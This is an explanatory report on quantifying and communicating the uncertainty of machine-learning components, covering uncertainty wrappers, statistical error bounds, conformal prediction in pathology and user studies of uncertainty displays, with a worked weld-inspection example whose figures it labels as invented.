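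*Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole runs. It estimates the probability that the final result will be correct and updates it after each step, using both the uncertainty of the model's text and the outcomes of tool calls. Tool outcomes, such as a failed software test, can provide evidence that the model's own signals miss. The method needs no extra runs and works with existing agents. In tests with five models in 15 environments, the basic version had the best average ranking scores on coding and retrieval. A variant that accounts separately for the length of the run, its history and its last step did better on interactive tasks.

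## When can an uncertainty estimate made during operation be trusted?

The plant operator needs to know how far to trust the reading on the screen now. The image model's 0.5 mm figure is an average over good and bad images, so the error on the current image could be larger or smaller. The model's own confidence score changes with the image, but it isn't guaranteed to be right. An uncertainty wrapper is a software component that engineers place around a trained model, and it is meant to give an estimate that is both specific to the situation and backed by statistics. With every output, it reports an upper bound on the chance of error at a chosen confidence level. Kläs and Sembach introduced it in 2019 at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering.

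### How the wrapper works

The wrapper covers three sources of error. *Model fit* concerns mistakes the model makes even under good conditions. *Input quality* concerns conditions that make mistakes more likely, such as blur or paint over a crack. *Scope compliance* concerns use outside the conditions the developers intended, such as on a type of steel they never considered.

Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how engineers deal with model fit and input quality:

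1. They choose factors that may affect the error rate and that the system can measure during operation. A car could detect rain with a rain sensor or with a separate network.
2. They run the model on cases with known answers and record the factors and whether each output was right.
3. They fit a decision tree, which splits the cases on one factor at a time until each final group contains cases with a similar error rate.
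4. They sort new cases into these groups and count the errors. The new cases must be representative of the intended use.
5. They turn each count into an upper bound on the group's error rate.

During operation, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and reports that group's bound. Experts can read the tree and check whether its splits make sense, which they can't do with the model's internal numbers.

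The wrapper estimates scope compliance separately, for example from a car's location or how closely recent inputs resemble the training data. Suppose the group's error bound is 2% and the chance of out-of-scope use is 5%. If engineers assume every output outside the scope is wrong, the total chance of error is at most 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%.

### The bound for each group

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

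p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n independent cases contain no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n, where 3 is the rounded value of −ln(0.05). The limit is 1.0% with no errors in 300 cases and 0.10% with none in 3,000. A single error in the 3,000 raises it to 0.16%.

A wrapper for the weld's image model might have the groups below, shown with invented numbers. An error here is a reading more than 1 mm too shallow.

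| Conditions | Test cracks | Errors | Error rate in the test | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image, bare steel | 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.1% |
| Clear image, painted steel | 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| Blurred image | 300 | 15 | 5.0% | 7.6% |

The model made no errors on clear images of either painted or bare steel, but the upper limit on its error rate is ten times as high for painted steel because the engineers had a tenth as many cases. This restricts how finely a tree can divide the conditions. Using more groups describes each situation better but leaves fewer cases in each group, which raises the limits.

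More groups also mean more bounds that could be wrong. In a tree with 20 groups and a 95% confidence level, up to one bound is too low on average. Published wrappers use confidence levels from 99% to 99.99%, which makes bounds less likely to be too low but also raises them. For a group with 300 cases and no errors, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1.0% at 95% confidence to 3.0% at 99.99%.

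### Very small failure rates

The same formula shows how many failure-free cases a test needs to demonstrate a given target.

| Target failure rate | Cases at 95% confidence | Cases at 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 917 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,206 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 92,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 9.2 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 9.2 billion |

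The weld forecast with independent errors gave a 0.0002 chance of exceeding the limit. To confirm that figure directly, the operator would have to follow about 15,000 similar cracks for five years without one reaching 8.0 mm. For a vehicle function that is allowed to fail dangerously once in 100 million hours, engineers would need 300 million failure-free hours. A thousand vehicles running day and night would take 34 years to accumulate them. Strictly, the count would start again whenever the developers changed the model.

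Simulation can supply many more cases, but the resulting bound applies only to simulated failures. Engineers then need evidence that the simulator reproduces the rare conditions that cause real failures, and they have few observations of those conditions to check it against.

Redundancy helps much less when failures are correlated. Two systems that each fail in 0.1% of cases will both fail in 0.0001% of cases if their failures are independent, but in about 0.03% with the correlation of 0.3 used earlier. An argument from redundancy therefore depends mostly on evidence of independence, such as different sensors and different physical principles, and that evidence is largely qualitative.

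### Adding other evidence to a test

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how engineers can combine a test with other numerical evidence. In its example, a car must stop at stop signs. A failure occurs if the recognition component misses a stop sign and gives no warning that its output may be wrong. The target is a failure rate of at most 0.2% at a confidence level of 99.99%.

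To demonstrate that its miss rate is no higher than 0.2% in a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, the model must miss fewer than 149, an observed rate below 0.15%. A test with only 4,600 images could also be enough, but only if the model missed none.

Three further considerations change how much failure the test may show:

- **Use outside the scope.** The developers intend the component for public streets in Germany. If 0.05% of uses fall outside the scope and engineers assume that the component always fails there, those uses take up a quarter of the target.
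- **Warnings during operation.** If a monitor catches 85 of 200 misses in a test, it catches at least about 30% of misses at the chosen confidence level.
- **A check on location.** If half of the out-of-scope uses happen abroad and a GPS check catches 99% of those, about half of the out-of-scope uses no longer count.

| Evidence included so far | Highest failure rate that the test may leave open | The same, if 0.1% of test labels are wrong |
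|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Out-of-scope use | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Warnings during operation | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| GPS check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

These percentages are upper limits from the test, so the observed rates must be lower. A model that missed 200 of the 100,000 signs would have an upper limit of 0.26% and fail even the least strict requirement. Each additional statistical bound also adds another chance of error. If two bounds each hold with 99.99% confidence, the confidence that both hold is guaranteed only to be at least 99.98%. The loss is small here but larger in an argument with many parts.

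The last column assumes that every wrong label hides a miss. This is pessimistic, but people and models tend to make errors on the same difficult images. With 0.1% of labels wrong, the simple test allows fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149. If 0.2% were wrong, no test on those data could demonstrate the target.

Kläs and colleagues recommend a complementary argument that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This argument covers design and analysis work that removes faults but doesn't show how often the remaining ones occur. The rest of the system can also prevent some of the component's failures from leading to hazards. For example, a car that receives a warning can slow down, switch to a simpler algorithm or ask the driver to take over. The model itself can then be allowed a higher failure rate, although 3,000 test cases still can't demonstrate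 a rate of one in a billion.

### Traffic signs in one image and in ten

Cameras usually see a traffic sign several times as the car approaches. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) used these repeated views to improve both the recognition and the wrapper. They added rain, darkness, dirt, motion blur and other defects to 1,307 image series of German traffic signs, using weather records and street locations to make the combinations realistic.

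After each image in a series of ten, the system took a majority vote over the images so far. The error rate averaged 7.89% for single images and 5.57% for the vote, and after the tenth image the vote was wrong in 3.69% of cases. Part of that late improvement comes from the sign appearing larger as the car gets closer, which also helps single-image recognition.

The extended wrapper uses four more factors: the share of earlier outputs that agree with the vote, the number of images, the number of different answers, and the total certainty of the outputs that agree. Its lowest bound, 0.72% at a confidence level of 99.9%, applied to 65.9% of cases. The ordinary wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice as high and applied to about half as many cases.

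The researchers also tried simpler rules for combining the single-image uncertainties. They compared the results by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated chance of error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise). Overconfidence is the part of the score that comes from stating too low a chance of error. Lower is better for both.

| Output | Uncertainty estimate | Brier score | Overconfidence |
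|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | Ordinary wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Vote | Ordinary wrapper on the latest image | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| Vote | Product of all uncertainties | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote | Lowest uncertainty so far | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Vote | Highest uncertainty so far | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote | Extended wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

The product was by far the most overconfident estimate, because a dirty lens can spoil several images in a row. Using the highest uncertainty avoids this problem but is nearly useless. Stating the vote's overall error rate of 5.57% every time would have given a better Brier score, 0.0526.

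Even the best bound, 0.72%, allows one wrong answer in 139. That could be enough to justify warning the driver or waiting for another image, but not to argue that the car may rely on the recognition alone.

The bound may also be too low, since the formula assumes independent cases and the calibration images showed only 392 different signs. The researchers used each sign's image series 28 times with different weather and took ten images each time, giving about 110,000 images. If engineers counted only the 392 signs as independent, even a test with no errors would give a bound of 1.7% at 99.9% confidence. The different weather adds information, so the effective number of independent cases lies between 392 and 110,000, but nobody can determine it from the data. An assessor should ask how many separate signs, plants or patients a bound is based on, as well as how many images.

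### Later versions of the wrapper

This question matters even more in the blood-test application that Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) describe in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*. Small networks first separate lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell) from the other cells in a blood sample, then classify the lymphocytes by subtype. The wrappers estimate the chance of error for every cell, and the software adds up these chances to get bounds on the count.

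Suppose the network labels 600 of 1,000 cells as lymphocytes, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other 400 as something else, each with a 2% chance. The lower bound is 600 × 0.99 = 594 lymphocytes, and the upper bound is 600 + 400 × 0.02 = 608. For a subtype, the lower bound multiplies the certainty that a cell is a lymphocyte by the certainty of its subtype. An exact product requires the subtype success rate given that the cell is a lymphocyte. The subtype wrappers' certainty is close to this rate because they learned only from lymphocytes.

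The calibration data contained 2.3 million cells, but from only 33 donors. If errors depend on the donor or on how the laboratory prepared the sample, the cells are far from independent. Thirty-three independent cases without an error would give a 95% upper confidence limit of 8.7% on the error rate. All 100 donors in the study were healthy, and the researchers built no scope model because every sample was within the intended scope. Doctors would use the test to look for immune disorders, so evidence from patients with them would be essential.

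The tree's estimated uncertainty can jump at the boundary between two groups, for example when a pedestrian is at 15.1 m instead of 14.9 m, although almost nothing has changed. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives on simulated street scenes. A random forest, which averages many trees, had a slightly better Brier score than the single tree (0.119 against 0.122), and the other four did worse. The paper also reports much more overconfidence for all five, but this may partly be an artefact of the calculation, which usually groups cases with identical estimates. Smooth estimates are nearly all different, so many groups would contain only one case, which can only be right or wrong.

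Wrappers and conformal prediction complement each other. A wrapper estimates the chance that a single answer is wrong, while conformal prediction gives a set of answers, called a prediction set, with guaranteed average coverage. In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), the wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for single answers. Combining the two methods gave the prediction sets that adapted best to the situation and came closest to the target coverage under specific conditions.

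The method also appears outside research papers. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes applying it to an existing AI component with the automotive engineering company IAV. Fraunhofer IESE also helped write a January 2024 German specification that uses wrappers as an example.

### Change in the mix and change in the errors

A bound for "clear image, painted steel" remains valid if painted welds become more common, because the error rate within that group doesn't change even though the plant's overall error rate rises. A single figure for the whole plant may not remain valid. In the earlier example with 95% coverage for fatigue cracks and 70% for corrosion cracks, overall coverage would fall from 90% to 82.5% if corrosion cracks grew to half of the total, even though coverage for each type would be unchanged.

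Group bounds fail when the error rate within a group changes. A new alloy might make cracks look shallower than they are, or a new scanner might add a kind of noise that none of the wrapper's factors measures. The wrapper would still report 1.0% for a clear image of painted steel.

The satellite classifier, HTC and Li's prediction sets, all described earlier, became less reliable on new data.

### Lung cancer slides

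*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TRUECAM, a system that sorts microscope slides into two types of lung cancer. TRUECAM is designed to detect unsuitable inputs before its coverage guarantee fails. It rejects slides that look unlike its training data, removes ambiguous regions from the others, and then applies conformal prediction. These steps correspond roughly to the wrapper's scope compliance, input quality and model fit. When the prediction set contains both types, the system leaves the decision to a pathologist.

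On lung cancer slides, with a coverage target of 95%, TRUECAM left about 15 patients undecided and reduced the number of wrong diagnoses from 14 to fewer than 4. Coverage is easy to misread here because a prediction set containing both cancer types always counts as correct. With a target of 99%, a version that did not remove ambiguous regions made one wrong diagnosis per 100 patients, but 1.9% of its definite answers were wrong, and this second figure is the one a doctor who sees a definite answer needs. Together, the two figures imply that the system left nearly half of the patients undecided.

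The researchers then added an equal number of patients with other cancers. Without a detector for unsuitable slides, coverage fell from the intended 95% to 47.8%. Coverage would be 47.5% if the sets were right for 95% of the lung cancer patients and for none of the others, so the size of the drop reflects the half-and-half mix. If only one patient in 100 had another cancer, coverage would be about 94%, and an average over all patients would hardly reveal that the system had given that patient an impossible diagnosis.

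TRUECAM's detector averages the network's highest class probability across selected regions of a slide. When this probability is low in most of those regions, the slide is more likely to be unsuitable. The detector's ranking score was 0.949, compared with 0.876 for the original network. But rejecting 99% of the patients with other cancers also meant rejecting 39% of those with lung cancer.

Suppose a hospital submits slides from 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have other cancers. At that setting, the detector would catch nine or all 10 of them, but it would also reject slides from about 386 lung cancer patients, so about 97% of its alarms would be false. With so many false alarms, pathologists may stop taking the alarms seriously, but a less sensitive setting would let more unsuitable slides through.

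Zhang and colleagues therefore added a correction that enlarges the prediction sets to allow for unsuitable slides that the detector misses. With both the detector and the correction, coverage stayed close to 95% as the share of other cancers varied, but more patients' cases were left undecided. Coverage fell when the researchers removed either part. The test used the same collection of other cancers throughout, and the researchers caution that unexpected slides in practice could get past any threshold chosen this way.

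Slides from a different set of hospitals are a more ordinary kind of shift. When the researchers used the detector to exclude the unfamiliar-looking ones, the system was more accurate on the rest. This made the model safer to transfer, but someone else has to diagnose the patients whose slides were excluded.

### What detectors catch and miss

Other detectors compare a batch of recent inputs with the training data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes SafeML, which measures the statistical distance between the two, estimates how much performance has fallen, and can involve a person when conditions have changed. The original SafeML method did not specify how large a distance should raise an alarm. *Keep your Distance* (2022) proposes a systematic way to set this threshold and to calculate how many inputs a batch needs.

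Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) converts the distance between new data and the training data into a figure for scope compliance. The developers blurred traffic-sign images or added fog to them, divided them into 1,500 batches of 50, and fitted a curve relating each batch's distance from the training data to the model's error rate. During operation, the software measures a new batch's distance and uses the curve to estimate the uncertainty.

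| Task | Familiar images | Images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0 to 0.11 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Person detection | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.43 to 0.47 |

The unfamiliar images for the traffic-sign model were house numbers, which should be easy to tell apart from traffic signs. For person detection they were street scenes, a more realistic test, and the estimates still separated the two datasets in all ten batches. The demonstration does not compare the estimates of 0.43 to 0.47 with the detector's actual error rate on those street scenes, so it shows that the software can detect a change, but not that the estimates can be trusted as error rates.

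Kläs and colleagues see no sound way to estimate what share of out-of-scope inputs an advanced detector will catch. Engineers can measure its false alarms on in-scope data, but they have no representative sample of the inputs that might fall outside the scope. A detector that catches 99% of slides showing other cancers may catch far fewer slides with a staining fault. Kläs and colleagues therefore recommend using such detectors as a last line of defence and leaving them out of the calculation. A GPS check is different because engineers can estimate how often it works.

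A batch method also reacts only after enough inputs have arrived, and one strange image among 50 may have little effect on the distance. A detector that uses only inputs cannot detect a change in how those inputs relate to the correct outputs. If cracks in a new alloy look the same as before but run deeper, the images will match the training data but the readings will be wrong, and only measurements of real cracks would reveal the error.

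### What recalibration can repair

If only the mix of conditions has changed, engineers can recalculate the overall error rate by weighting the old error rate for each condition by how often that condition now occurs. They don't need correct answers for the new data.

If the errors themselves have changed, engineers need cases from the new conditions with known answers. With 99 newly measured cracks, they can set a new conformal threshold and again get 90% coverage on average, as long as conditions then stay stable. If the model now consistently underestimates crack depth by 0.3 mm, they can correct that too. But if the readings have become more scattered, recalibration only widens the intervals, perhaps so much that engineers can't clear any weld.

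Recalibration also doesn't make a model's uncertainty estimates better at separating good outputs from bad ones, as Lin and colleagues found with their agents' forecasts. To improve that separation, engineers need better signals, more suitable training data or a different model.

Bounds for rare errors take the longest to restore. Ninety-nine new cracks are enough for a conformal interval with 90% coverage, but the 0.1% limit for clear images of bare steel required 3,000 cases without an error. For a new alloy whose errors may differ, 99 cases without an error show only that the error rate is below 3.0%, with 95% confidence. Until the engineers have measured more cases, the operator would have to work with that limit or send welds in the new alloy to a technician.

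## What should a report of uncertainty contain, and how do readers use it?

The image model's figure of 0.5 mm may pass unchanged through a data file, a test report and a safety case, and still mislead its last reader. Xia and colleagues describe three ways this happens, which they call semantic drift, object drift and role mismatch.

**Semantic drift** is a change in how people interpret a figure. Suppose the engineers write the depth as "4.0 ± 0.5 mm", where 0.5 mm is one standard deviation. A colleague assumes that ±0.5 mm is a 95% interval, converts it to a standard deviation of 0.26 mm and repeats the forecast with independent errors. The colleague calculates the chance of exceeding 8.0 mm as about 0.000004 instead of 0.0002, which is nearly fifty times too low.

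Readers can make the same mistake with scores that have no unit. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that outlines diseased tissue on MRI scans and gives an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. The score is a rescaled entropy, not a probability of error. In the most uncertain third of the test patients, the average score was 0.79, but only 18% of the pixels were wrong.

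**Object drift** occurs when readers apply a figure to something other than what it describes. The 0.5 mm is the uncertainty in the crack's present depth. If a summary lists "depth in five years: 5.5 mm, uncertainty: 0.5 mm", readers will apply it to the forecast, whose standard deviation is at least 0.71 mm. They would then calculate a chance of about one in 3.5 million that the crack exceeds the limit, when the chance is one in 5,000 even if the errors are independent. A broader version of this mistake is treating low uncertainty about one output as evidence that the whole system is reliable.

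**Role mismatch** occurs when people use a figure for a decision that needs stronger evidence than the figure provides. In the tuberculosis study, 84% of the poor outlines scored above 0.52 in a test on 50 patients, so the score can help a doctor decide which scans to check first. But the paper also proposes sending scans that score below 0.52 on to automated measurement and surgical planning. About one in ten of those scans had a poor outline, and with so few patients the true share could be as high as 27%.

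### Five parts of an uncertainty statement

To make such changes visible, Xia and colleagues attach a five-part description to every figure. It lists the signal (the figure itself), the object of concern, the decision role, the reuse locus (where somebody can take the figure and act on it), and a pair of names (whose uncertainty it is and who uses it). The table gives all five parts at three points in the weld chain.

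| Part | Passed to the forecast step | On the operator's screen | In the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Standard deviation of 0.5 mm | Chance of 0.006 | 188 of 200 depth intervals contained the measured depth |
| Object of concern | The depth reading for one weld | Whether this weld will pass 8.0 mm within five years | Whether the image model suits this plant |
| Decision role | Helps to clear or flag the weld automatically | Tells a person how far to rely on the forecast | Supports a claim about safe operation |
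| Reuse locus | A field in the chain's data | The screen | A test report that outlasts the run |
| Whose uncertainty, and who uses it | The image model's; the forecast step | The whole chain's; the operator | The system's; the assessor |

The figure of 0.006 is the earlier result for a growth model that uses the depth reading and a straight-line forecast whose error is in an unknown direction. The 200 test cracks are invented, like the other weld figures.

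Reading across a row shows what changes between two points. Most rows change at every step, so the engineers can't simply copy a figure from one column to the next. They need the growth model's uncertainty and an assumption about dependence to get from 0.5 mm to 0.006, and a test on many cracks to reach the claim about the plant.

### A minimum report

The five parts identify a figure, but an assessor also has to check whether the figure is right. The report needs at least the eight items below to make that possible.

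| Item | Entry for the weld | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Greatest depth of the crack in this weld, five years after the inspection | Measurement practice |
| Value, interval and coverage | 5.5 mm; 3.5 to 7.5 mm with 95% coverage; chance of 0.006 of exceeding 8.0 mm | Measurement practice |
| Method | First-order formula, normal distribution, with the version of each model | Measurement practice; the model versions are an inference |
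| Test conditions | 200 cracks in two kinds of steel, one type of scanner, clear images | Xia and colleagues |
| Sources included and left out | Included: image noise, disagreement between networks, growth, straight-line error. Left out: labelling bias, other steels | Measurement practice for the first list, inference for the second |
| Assumed dependence | The growth rate depends on the depth reading; all other errors are independent | Measurement practice |
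| Evidence of calibration | 94% of the 95% depth intervals held; nobody has checked the five-year forecast | Guidance on diagnostic studies |
| Uses it supports | Comparison with the 8.0 mm limit for the tested steels | Inference from role mismatch |

Most of what an uncertainty report should contain comes from measurement science. In JCGM's vocabulary of metrology, an uncertainty budget should include the measurement model, the estimates and their uncertainties, the covariances and the types of distribution. A report on a trained model also needs separate entries for the version and the permitted uses, because the model may be moved to another plant or updated, whereas a laboratory usually calibrates an instrument for a known purpose.

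*Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media*, a review of AI for ear infections, recommends that diagnostic studies report performance for each disease, confidence intervals and how often the system gives an uncertain output. If a model gives probabilities, the study should also check their calibration by comparing them with actual outcomes. The review points to two reporting guidelines, STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI. The frequency of uncertain outputs would be a useful ninth item for a system that can decline to answer, because TRUECAM had a low error rate but left many patients without a decision.

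The 94% needs an interval too. With 188 successes in 200 independent cracks, the 95% confidence interval for the true coverage is 90 to 97%.

A brain-tumour study from the University of California, San Francisco shows why a report should give the test conditions alongside the coverage figure. In *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging*, Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues (2026) trained five networks of three designs to outline meningiomas, a common brain tumour, and to give a 95% interval for the tumour's volume. The intervals contained the volume that specialists had measured for 93% of 68 scans from the researchers' own hospital, but for 73% of scans from 353 patients at Duke University. The researchers also tested Monte Carlo dropout for comparison, and its coverage fell from about 70% to about 20%.

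The outlines were as accurate at Duke as at UCSF, with a median overlap of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so an accuracy test would not have revealed that the intervals had become much too narrow. Guennoun and colleagues suggest that part of the drop in coverage may have occurred because software had removed the skull from the Duke images. The paper's abstract describes the volume estimates as well calibrated and mentions the Duke patients only as confirmation that the method generalises. Someone who copied "95% interval, well calibrated" from the abstract into a safety case for a third hospital would not know that coverage had fallen to 73% at Duke.

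The same paper shows why a report should state how it assumes errors at different points are related. Each point in the scan has a probability of being tumour, with a 95% range. For the lower end of the volume interval, the researchers count only the points that would still be classed as tumour at the bottom of their ranges, and for the upper end they count those that would be at the top. This assumes that all the points are wrong in the same direction. Feiner and colleagues made the opposite assumption by drawing every pixel independently in their brain-volume chain, and got uncertainties that looked too small. Both methods produce a volume with an uncertainty, and a reader who sees only that result cannot tell which assumption was used.

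As for permitted uses, suppose the operator wants to know whether a crack has grown since last year. The reading was 3.4 mm then and is 4.0 mm now, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. If the two errors are independent, the difference of 0.6 mm has a standard deviation of 0.71 mm and could easily be noise. But the same model read the crack both times and may have made much the same error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference is only 0.32 mm, and the growth is probably real. A report on single readings doesn't give this correlation, so the operator can't tell which standard deviation applies. Guennoun and colleagues propose their intervals for telling tumour growth from measurement noise, and illustrate this use with four patients. Their coverage test concerns single volumes, so it is weak support for statements about change.

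### The uncertainty budget for the weld

The budget below lists the sources that contribute to the 0.006. Its first-order calculation treats the depth error as a shared cause, so there is no covariance term and the variances from each source add up.

| Source | Where the figure comes from | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity | Contribution to forecast | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
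| Noise in the image reading | The networks' own noise estimates | 0.40 mm | 1.8 | 0.72 mm | 52% |
| Disagreement between networks | Spread of five networks | 0.30 mm | 1.8 | 0.54 mm | 29% |
| Growth rate, apart from the depth reading | Cracks that others have tracked for years | 0.06 mm a year | 5 years | 0.30 mm | 9% |
| Straight-line forecast | Comparison with a more exact growth curve | 0.30 mm | 1 | 0.30 mm | 9% |
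| Labels that are all too shallow | No evidence | Not estimated | 1.8 | Unknown | |
| Steels outside the test | Excluded from the permitted uses | Not estimated | Unknown | Unknown | |
| **Total of the estimated sources** | | | | **0.99 mm** | **100%** |

The shares add up to 99% because of rounding.

Engineers can use the budget to decide where to spend money. If a better scanner removed all the noise, the standard deviation of the forecast would fall to 0.69 mm and the chance of exceeding the limit to about 0.0001. If more training data removed all the disagreement between networks, the figures would be 0.84 mm and 0.001. This comparison relies on the split between noise and disagreement, which is harder to defend than the total.

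The row without a number may matter more than any other. If every label was 0.3 mm too shallow, the forecast would be 0.54 mm too shallow, because the growth model also uses the reading. The chance of exceeding 8.0 mm would then be about 0.024, four times the reported figure. Leaving the row out would make the table look complete, and entering zero would be worse. If the row says "not estimated", the assessor can at least ask about the labels, and the engineers could answer by remeasuring a sample of the labelled cracks.

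### What four readers need from it

**The next software component** needs the figure in a fixed format because it cannot interpret a footnote. The format should include the unit, the type of figure (a standard deviation or half the width of an interval, for example), any dependence on other inputs, the model version and a flag for readings outside the tested conditions. If the forecast step's input doesn't record that the growth rate already depends on the depth reading, the step will combine 0.5 mm and 0.10 mm a year as independent errors and get 0.71 mm. Xia and colleagues recommend making this information part of the interface's specification, but add that richer descriptions are harder to pass between components than a single number.

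**The design engineer** needs the whole uncertainty budget, with sensitivities and with error rates for each condition. This reader also has the most use for separate figures on noise and lack of knowledge. Guennoun and colleagues consider a single combined interval more practical in a clinic, but suggest that the separate parts may matter more for developing the model and choosing training data.

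**The operator** has to decide about one weld, often in a few minutes. The chance of exceeding the depth limit is more useful for this decision than the standard deviation of the depth, provided the report also states the period covered and the action to take. A screen might read: "Of 1,000 welds with this forecast, about 6 would pass 8.0 mm within five years. Plant limit: 1 in 1,000. Send a technician." If the weld is made of an untested steel, the screen should not show a chance.

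**The assessor** needs all eight items and enough detail to repeat the calculation. Xia and colleagues argue that uncertainty should limit what a safety argument claims, not just be reported alongside the claim. For the weld, this would mean limiting the claim "the crack will stay below 8.0 mm" to the steels, scanner and model version in the test. An assessor needs to know that nobody has checked the labels, but may not mind whether the chance is 0.006 or 0.007.

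The four versions should come from the same record. If somebody writes the operator's text by hand, for instance, it may still give the old probability after the engineers have updated the image model.

### What happens when people see an AI's uncertainty

A complete report can still fail to improve anyone's decisions. UCSF's news article on the brain-tumour study is titled *Can Uncertainty Scores Help Experts Trust AI Brain Tumor Analysis*, but the study does not answer that question. Guennoun and colleagues compared the networks' intervals and maps with specialists' outlines. They left it to future studies to measure whether doctors trust the results more or treat patients differently.

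Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, measured behaviour. They gave 192 people with a degree, some experience of language models and no medical job eight hard medical questions each, with answers written in advance by GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group of 48 saw no uncertainty. The others saw one figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the reasoning, or words shaded according to the model's uncertainty about them.

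| Display | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 52% | 4.25 | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | 55% | 4.09 | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 67% | 52% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | 57% | 4.16 | 65% |

None of the displays made people more accurate. Shading single words increased agreement with the AI by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers. The other two displays made people less sure of their own answers.

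The display for each reasoning step is the closest to what an engineer might build for a chain, but it had the worrying effect of making participants check other sources less. They opened a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display let people judge the answer without leaving the page. That would be a benefit if the uncertainty figures were reliable, but the researchers deliberately did not select for reliable ones, and language models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The trial also can't isolate the effect of detail, because each display used different graphics, and the shaded words used token probabilities while the other two displays used the model's stated confidence. It is best read as a test of displays that a company could add to a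 chatbot today.

Verbal hedges have had mixed results. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but...", worked less well. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes another study in which hedging lowered both confidence and acceptance without making people more accurate. The results are compatible if the hedges differed in how well they tracked errors. For example, if a system is right 80% of the time and hedging makes people reject one answer in ten regardless of whether it is correct, they will reject, on average, four right answers for every wrong one.

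The same paper describes a trial in which displaying the AI's confidence did not improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. This matters for any design that sends uncertain cases to a person, because an operator who looks at the same blurred image of the weld may do no better than the network. A technician with an ultrasonic probe would have new information. In another trial the paper covers, feedback on the AI's past performance influenced people more than its stated confidence did, even when that confidence was accurate. An operator might therefore learn more from the model's record on similar welds than from a more precise confidence score.

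Explaining the uncertainty seems to add little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people received AI advice with an explanation of its uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. Their confidence in their own decisions averaged between 5.7 and 5.8 on a seven-point scale in all three groups. The AI's level of certainty did affect their confidence, but only by about a quarter of a point, from an average of about 5.6 when certainty was low to about 5.9 when it was high.

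*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found, in an evaluation with 16 participants, that confidence was similar with explanations (5.75 on a seven-point scale) and without them (5.69). Without explanations, participants who accepted more of the advice tended to be less confident, so the number of accepted recommendations is a poor measure of how sure people feel about their decisions.

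The tuberculosis study by Duan, Wang and colleagues is the only trial here in which doctors used an uncertainty map. Nine doctors of varying experience each reviewed 30 scans with the network's outline, half of them with the coloured uncertainty map on top. With the map, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Trust rose most among the least experienced doctors.

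Higher trust and shorter reviews are good only if the doctors still notice the bad outlines. The researchers chose ten good, ten middling and ten poor outlines but reported average trust over all of them, so readers cannot tell whether trust rose only for the good ones. The doctors also rated the quality of the outlines higher when they saw the map (3.7 against 3.4), although the map did not change the outlines. In four of the five cases where the network had clearly failed, the map flagged the badly outlined area. The researchers do not report how often the doctors noticed or corrected these errors.

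Other visual displays have worked better. Villavicencio and colleagues cite one study in which people performed a task better when a display represented uncertainty as distance, and another in which an ordered scale helped people adjust how they used a model. They also cite an experiment in which people saw every step of a language model's workflow. This made them more critical but overloaded them, and the combined performance of people and model did not improve.

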